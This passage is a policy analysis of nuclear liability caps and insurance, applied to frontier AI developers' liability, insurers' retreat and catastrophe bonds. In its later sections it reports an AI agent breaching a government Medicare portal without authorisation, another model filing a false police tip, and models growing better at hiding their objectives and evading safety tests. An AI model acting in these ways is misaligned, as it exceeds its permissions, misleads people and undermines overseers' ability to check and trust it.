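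As with other caps, owners save nothing by reducing damage above the limit. A safeguard that cut an accident's damage from $57 billion to $20 billion would not reduce their charges.

Congress also limited the payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so an owner would take almost seven years to pay the full charge. The limit makes it more likely that smaller companies can pay, as Arceneaux and colleagues found that some might struggle with more than $50 million a year. But the limit slows compensation, because the pool could collect only about $2.3 billion a year.

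### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island remains the most expensive nuclear accident for American liability insurers. When one of its reactors partly melted down in March 1979, the insurers had $140 million available. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that they advanced living expenses to evacuated families and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake's Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance* reports that a 1981 settlement provided $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund.

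The insurers paid about $71 million, roughly half of what they had available. About $42 million went to claims and $29 million to legal and other expenses. The emergency payments were fast, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. More than 150 cases followed the accident, and in 1988 Congress responded by letting federal courts take over such claims and combine them.

The accident cost much more inside the plant than outside it. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Reactor owners, like airlines but unlike AI developers, therefore have a strong reason to prevent an accident even if they never pay a victim.

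### Inspections by insurers and by the industry

Inspections are the best evidence that insurance encourages care. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that had 23 member companies in 2019, sells all the liability insurance for American reactors. Its engineers regularly inspect plants and share their reports and recommendations with the owners, according to a 2022 dissertation by Gudgel that Trout cites.

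The pool's prices probably matter less than its inspections. It gives discounts for a good operating record, but a reactor's size and location affect the premium most. In 2025, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A 20% discount would save only about $220,000 a year, which a large reactor earns in a few hours. The pool sets aside about three quarters of each premium for claims. After ten years, it refunds part of that money based on the whole industry's record, so each owner gets only a small share of the benefit of its own care, as with the shared charge. In 2018, the pool returned 92% of the money it had set aside in 2008.

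After Three Mile Island, the industry also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practices. Trout reports that researchers have found it very effective. In an example he takes from Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, a power company ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute shared them with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer were fired as a result. Few insurers or courts could have changed a company's management so directly.

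This is good evidence that an industry can police itself, but weak evidence that the liability rules were the reason. Congress created the shared charge just over three years before the accident, but owners set up the institute only after the accident. The charge was then at most $5 million per reactor, perhaps too little to motivate them. Trout himself attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the public trust that all the companies shared and the constant threat of regulation. One badly run plant could turn the public against all the others, regardless of who compensated the victims.

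Insurance does help enforce membership in the institute, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own together, requires its members to join. But the company wants safe plants mainly because it insures the owners against damage to their own sites, though it also carried 27% of the liability pool's risk in 2019. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this property insurance for each site, and that requirement did not come from Price-Anderson's cap on payments to the public.

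### What the cap is worth to owners

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service reports this objection without estimating the subsidy, but the NRC's figures allow a rough calculation. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of damage to a reactor core over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. In plant owners' studies of the most severe accidents, the damage outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion.

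Most core-damage accidents would not cause a loss that large. If one such accident in ten did $57 billion of damage, the part above the cap would average about $20 million a year, or $210,000 per reactor. If the damage were $200 billion, the subsidy would be close to $1 million a year per reactor. Both amounts are small compared with the several hundred million dollars of electricity a large reactor sells each year. But the one-in-ten share is a guess, and the subsidy would grow in proportion to it.

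By the lower estimate, the cap does not greatly weaken the incentive to take care. If an owner had to pay for all damage above the cap and could afford to, halving the risk at its plant would save it only about $105,000 more a year.

Investors value protection from liability at more than the average loss. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), nuclear-news' summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes how a plan to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials assured them they would not be, but had not put the promise in writing. The act's insurance covers anyone who might be liable for an accident, including designers and suppliers, and insurers say this lets them put all their money behind one policy per site. The drawback is that a supplier whose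 faulty part causes an accident may pay the victims nothing.

### Countries without a cap

Germany and Japan don't cap a reactor operator's liability, which should give operators a stronger incentive to be careful. In practice, the limit is whatever the company can pay. Both countries also require operators to secure a fixed sum in advance, through insurance or other guarantees. Arceneaux and colleagues found that $13.4 billion in private money would be available after an accident in the United States, compared with $2.8 billion in Germany, which has since closed its reactors, and $1.1 billion in Japan. The American total was larger than the next ten countries' combined.

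Operators in Japan had unlimited liability when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The damage exceeded $200 billion, more than the operator could pay, and the government had to provide money. The American cap would also have fallen far short. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one American site released radiation, the limit would be $47.8 billion, counting the full shared charge three times. If the NRC or a court treated the releases as one accident, the limit would be about $16.3 billion. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not specify a source for the money.

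These cases show that a capped industry with a large compulsory insurance pool can have more money ready for victims than operators with unlimited liability and less compulsory cover. They are weak evidence of how liability rules affect operators' care, because each country had only one major accident, and a natural disaster caused the one in Japan.

### The federal regulator

The NRC licenses every commercial reactor and writes detailed rules for running it. It added safety requirements after Three Mile Island, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and Fukushima. Every American plant has been subject to both the NRC and Price-Anderson, so comparing plants cannot isolate the effect of the liability rules. The NRC also makes the industry's self-inspection more effective, since a company that ignores its peers has to worry that they will report it.

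The NRC is now rewriting its rules under a presidential order to complete sweeping reforms by the end of 2026. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a 339-page proposal that would require fewer reports of nonemergency events, allow more flexible control room staffing and change the requirements on earthquake risk. The NRC aims to do this without compromising safety. If the new rules demand less of owners, safety will depend more on inspections by insurers and the industry itself, which have always been backed by strict federal regulation.

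## Frontier AI companies: exposure, insurance and evidence today

OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at more than $1 trillion, yet OpenAI reportedly has less liability insurance than a single American nuclear plant. These facts matter because a cap changes a developer's incentives only if the developer could otherwise pay more, and compulsory insurance helps only if insurers will sell it. The reversed burden of proof can help only victims who know which company to sue.

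### What developers could pay

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The sale and a private placement raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Some of that probably went to existing shareholders, who also planned to sell shares.

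SB 3444 in Illinois and the ARCH Act both use $1 billion of property damage as a threshold for catastrophe. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 billion in less than six days. The bills' other main threshold is 100 deaths, which would also cost about $1 billion if juries awarded $10 million for each. Anthropic could easily pay for harm at either threshold.

OpenAI could probably find $1 billion too, but less easily. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it lost $10.9 billion on its operations in those three months, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). It depends on investors, who might stop lending or buying shares after a disaster.

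Victims also can't rely on a company's high valuation for compensation, because its share price would fall after a serious accident. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. One equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion of rent over five years, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other contracts, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). A $100 billion judgment might therefore bankrupt Anthropic even though its cash would cover the sum, and victims would then compete with its landlords and suppliers for what was left.

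### Where a cap would bind

The table shows what a developer with $131 billion would pay after losing in court, assuming it could spend all of it on victims. The $16.3 billion cap is for large American reactors, and the $200 billion cap is Trout's.

| Loss | No cap | $1 billion cap | $16.3 billion cap | $200 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million (the hospital accident) | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million |
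| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $16.3 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $131 billion | $1 billion | $16.3 billion | $131 billion |

None of these caps would reduce liability for the hospital accident or for one that only just reached the bills' thresholds, so the bargain would affect such accidents only by reversing the burden of proof. A $1 billion cap would remove 90% of the liability for a $10 billion accident, and a cap as high as the nuclear one would remove most of the liability for a $100 billion accident.

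Trout's cap would not reduce what a developer with $131 billion would have to pay. But Anthropic may now have more than $200 billion, in which case the cap would limit its payment, as it would Alphabet's. His argument that a high cap gives developers more to lose therefore fits the industry less well than when he made it in 2024. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026. If lawmakers fixed a cap in dollars, a developer's wealth could exceed it within a year or two, and indexing the cap to consumer prices would hardly help.

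Losses of $100 billion are within the range that insurers now discuss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the economy several trillion dollars, because it triggers a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Tort law rarely compensates purely financial harm, so courts would probably not award most of the wider loss, and even without a cap the developer would be liable for only a few percent of the total.

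Developers also use contracts to cap what customers can recover from them, though Anthropic warns in its prospectus that courts may not uphold those limits, Franzen reports. Some of Anthropic's agreements with outside testers, however, leave it with uncapped liability for certain claims by third parties. A legal cap would therefore matter most for people who have no contract with the developer, such as the hospital's patients.

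### Insurers are withdrawing

Many businesses have insurance against AI accidents without having asked for it, because their policies covering cyberattacks or professional mistakes were written before generative AI spread and don't exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage and have not charged for it.

Insurers are now trying to stop covering AI-related damage under corporate policies. State regulators in the US approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval only permits an insurer to exclude AI, so the approval rate doesn't show how many customers have lost cover, but CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal when policies next come up for renewal.

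CSIS explains the retreat with a nine-part test that insurers have long used to decide whether they can cover a risk. Generative AI fails three parts outright. Nobody knows how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. The last failure matters most for safety because, in Shavell's model, insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how much care the customer takes.

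A few insurers sell cover for AI. CFC wrote it into seven of its product lines in June 2026, Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern AI before it will cover them. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so even the largest would not fully cover the $70 million hospital accident.

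OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, compared with the $500 million that insurers provide for one American nuclear site. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright suit by authors. It warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

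Insurers' retreat from AI coverage makes developers more attractive defendants. If the billing firm's insurer excludes AI, the hospital has little reason to sue that firm instead of the company that trained the agent. The retreat also makes a plan like Trout's hard to start, because insurance up to $200 billion would be more than 600 times what OpenAI reportedly has.

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, and think insurers could offer individual businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on standards for testing agents. Several contributors work for insurers, and the lead author's company insures AI, so they have an interest in being optimistic. The main obstacle they identify is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same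 day, whereas insurers make money by covering losses that happen independently. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider excluding losses from failures at the model's supplier, which are the accidents for which a frontier developer would be responsible.

### Whether insurance would improve safety

If insurance became available, it would not necessarily make developers more careful. Trout argued in December 2025 that insurance can reduce harm only if something already distorts a company's decisions. If a developer already gave full weight to every harm it might cause, insurance could not make it more careful and might make it less careful.

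Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI besides the limit on what companies can pay. Developers are racing for market share. Safety research costs them money immediately, while competitors share the benefits. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them. Founders who have never seen a catastrophe may underestimate how likely one is. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophes that harm outsiders, whom market forces protect least. An insurer can inspect a developer, base the developer's premium on its own record, or refuse to cover it.

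Trout also concludes that insurance works best if the law makes one party liable without proof of fault. This favors strict liability over presumed fault, because under presumed fault an insurer must predict not just accidents but also how juries will judge the developer's care.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect much less from insurers, based on two decades of insurance against cyberattacks. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They judged customers' security mainly from questionnaires, which missed the technical details, and based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security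 often saved nothing. Insurers that asked harder questions risked losing customers to competitors that didn't.

Cyber insurers also helped customers in ways that did not improve safety. They brought in lawyers soon after an attack, partly to keep investigators' findings out of later lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that stricter liability for AI would have the same result, with insurers demanding symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

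This is strong evidence about competing insurers with thousands of small customers, but weaker evidence about Trout's proposal, which would have one specialist insurer inspect a handful of developers. The American nuclear pool is closer to that proposal, and its inspections seem to have worked, though a strict regulator backed them up. An AI insurer would have no such regulator. According to Trout and colleagues, its data would also go out of date quickly, because the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. They suggest that insurers test agents directly and use the scores instead of past claims.

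### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that investors cover AI catastrophe risks that insurers won't. Their plan is modeled on the bonds insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return, like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the entity pays out the money and the investors lose it.

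A developer that scored well on an independent safety index would pay investors a lower return on its bonds. In the initial pricing, investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand an annual return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million.

That is at most half of the $1 billion threshold and 0.5% of a $100 billion catastrophe. The incentive would also be tiny at first. A developer that halved its expected losses might save $5 million a year, which Anthropic spends in little more than an hour. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would strengthen the incentive but still leave most of such a catastrophe uncovered. The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. If nobody would buy one at a plausible price, that would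 suggest the danger is greater than developers admit.

Proof is also a problem for this design. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. If it pays after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources without permission, they could receive money sooner, but somebody has to detect the event and report it honestly.

### Who knew what the agents had done

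Two incidents in 2026 show how hard that can be. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

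Neither incident did much damage. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, and the police site had marked the tip as spam. Still, both incidents help show who can prove what happened. A website's records might show that somebody logged in or filled out a form, but they would rarely show that the visitor was an AI agent or which company was running it. The developers had that information, and outsiders waited two to three months for it. The police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting, so a developer can apparently hold the relevant records for weeks without noticing what is in them.

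The reversed burden of proof does not help a victim during that wait, because nobody can sue a developer without knowing it was involved. Some victims may never find out. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The company under attack would see the break-in but not the use of AI.

Reversing the burden could make developers slower to disclose. Under the present rule, a developer that admits its agent broke into a hospital's network still has a good chance of winning in court, but if fault were presumed, the admission could lose it the case. A cap would limit the damages it then had to pay. Lawmakers could also copy American oil spill law, under which a company keeps its cap only if it reports the spill and cooperates with officials. A developer that hid an incident for three months would then face uncapped liability.

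Presumed fault depends on careful developers being able to prove their care in court, which may get harder. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at hiding their objectives and getting around some safety techniques, so the company may become less able to measure how well they behave. If a model can pass a test and then misbehave, a record of passed tests is weaker evidence of care. Careful developers would then lose more often, which would weaken the bargain's safety incentive.

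### Chatbot injury suits

Families who blame a chatbot for a death or a mental breakdown usually know which product was involved, and they can often read the conversations on the victim's phone or account. But they lack information held by the developer, such as what its tests had shown about vulnerable users and whether anybody acted on the results. A presumption of fault would help them with this problem.

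A bargain that reversed the burden of proof on fault alone would still leave families to prove causation, which may be harder. A suicide usually has several causes, so a family has to persuade a jury that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had responded differently.

Courts have decided little of this so far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether the company was careless or whether its chatbot caused the death. Seven more families sued in November 2025, AI Frontiers reports, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn. A court must answer that question before it considers fault, and reversing the burden of proof would not affect the answer.

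These cases therefore do not show how often a careless AI developer loses today. The 15% in the theory section remains an assumption, and settlements make it hard to replace with data. They do show that developers already pay something in cases that never reach a verdict, so today's safety incentive may be stronger than judgments alone suggest.

### Whether liability affects safety spending

Schwarcz and Wolff think liability can help with some AI risks, such as self-driving car accidents, where insurers can collect good data. For the most serious risks, they would rely more on reporting rules like those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers disclose their risks and safeguards. The law's fines are at most $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

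Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on California's plans in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance depends on liability, because a company that expects never to pay for harming people has no reason to insure against it. Making insurance compulsory doesn't solve this, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and a safe harbor would make those claims rare however dangerous the model was. They also argue that liability is particularly well suited to extreme risks, since it grows with the harm and lets the company choose its own precautions, whereas regulators would have to know in advance which precautions work.

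The two sides partly agree, since Weil and Arnold accept that insurers may struggle to model some AI risks and want transparency rules alongside liability. They disagree mainly about whether victims can trace harm to a developer. Weil and Arnold expect that they generally can, while Schwarcz and Wolff warn that in some cases nobody may be able to tell what role AI played. The Medicare breach and the false police tip give both sides some support, because the agents' actions came to light, but only months later.

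Schwarcz and Wolff's case against liability depends mostly on how insurers behave, so it applies less well to the largest developers. Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion settlement itself, which gives it a direct reason to avoid another, whatever insurers do. The argument is stronger for smaller companies that use AI agents and depend on insurance.

Liability is probably a weak influence on safety spending at present, even for a rich developer. Suppose, with invented odds, that a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident and that victims win 15% of the time. Its expected liability would be $150 million a year. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, so this would be less than half a percent of its yearly costs. If presumed fault raised victims' success rate to 90%, expected liability would rise to $900 million a year.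 Adding a $16.3 billion cap would reduce it to $147 million, about the same as without either change.

Some precautions cost more than that. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At that rate, turning those customers away at the start would have cost it between $800 million and $1.1 billion in six months. The prospectus also warns that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). This confirms that the company sees a commercial downside to more testing, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has cut testing to keep up, because a prospectus lists every risk that might later lead shareholders to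 sue.

Developers sometimes take costly precautions anyway. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

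The stated reasons for the delay had nothing to do with lawsuits, though a company has little to gain by announcing that it fears them. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which gives him a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the courts. Anthropic also faces pressure from its staff, many of whom joined because of its safety mission. The company warns in its prospectus that they might leave if they thought it was neglecting that mission. A cap on liability would leave such motives intact, but they vary from company to company and can fade as managers change or competition grows, while a law on damages applies to every developer.
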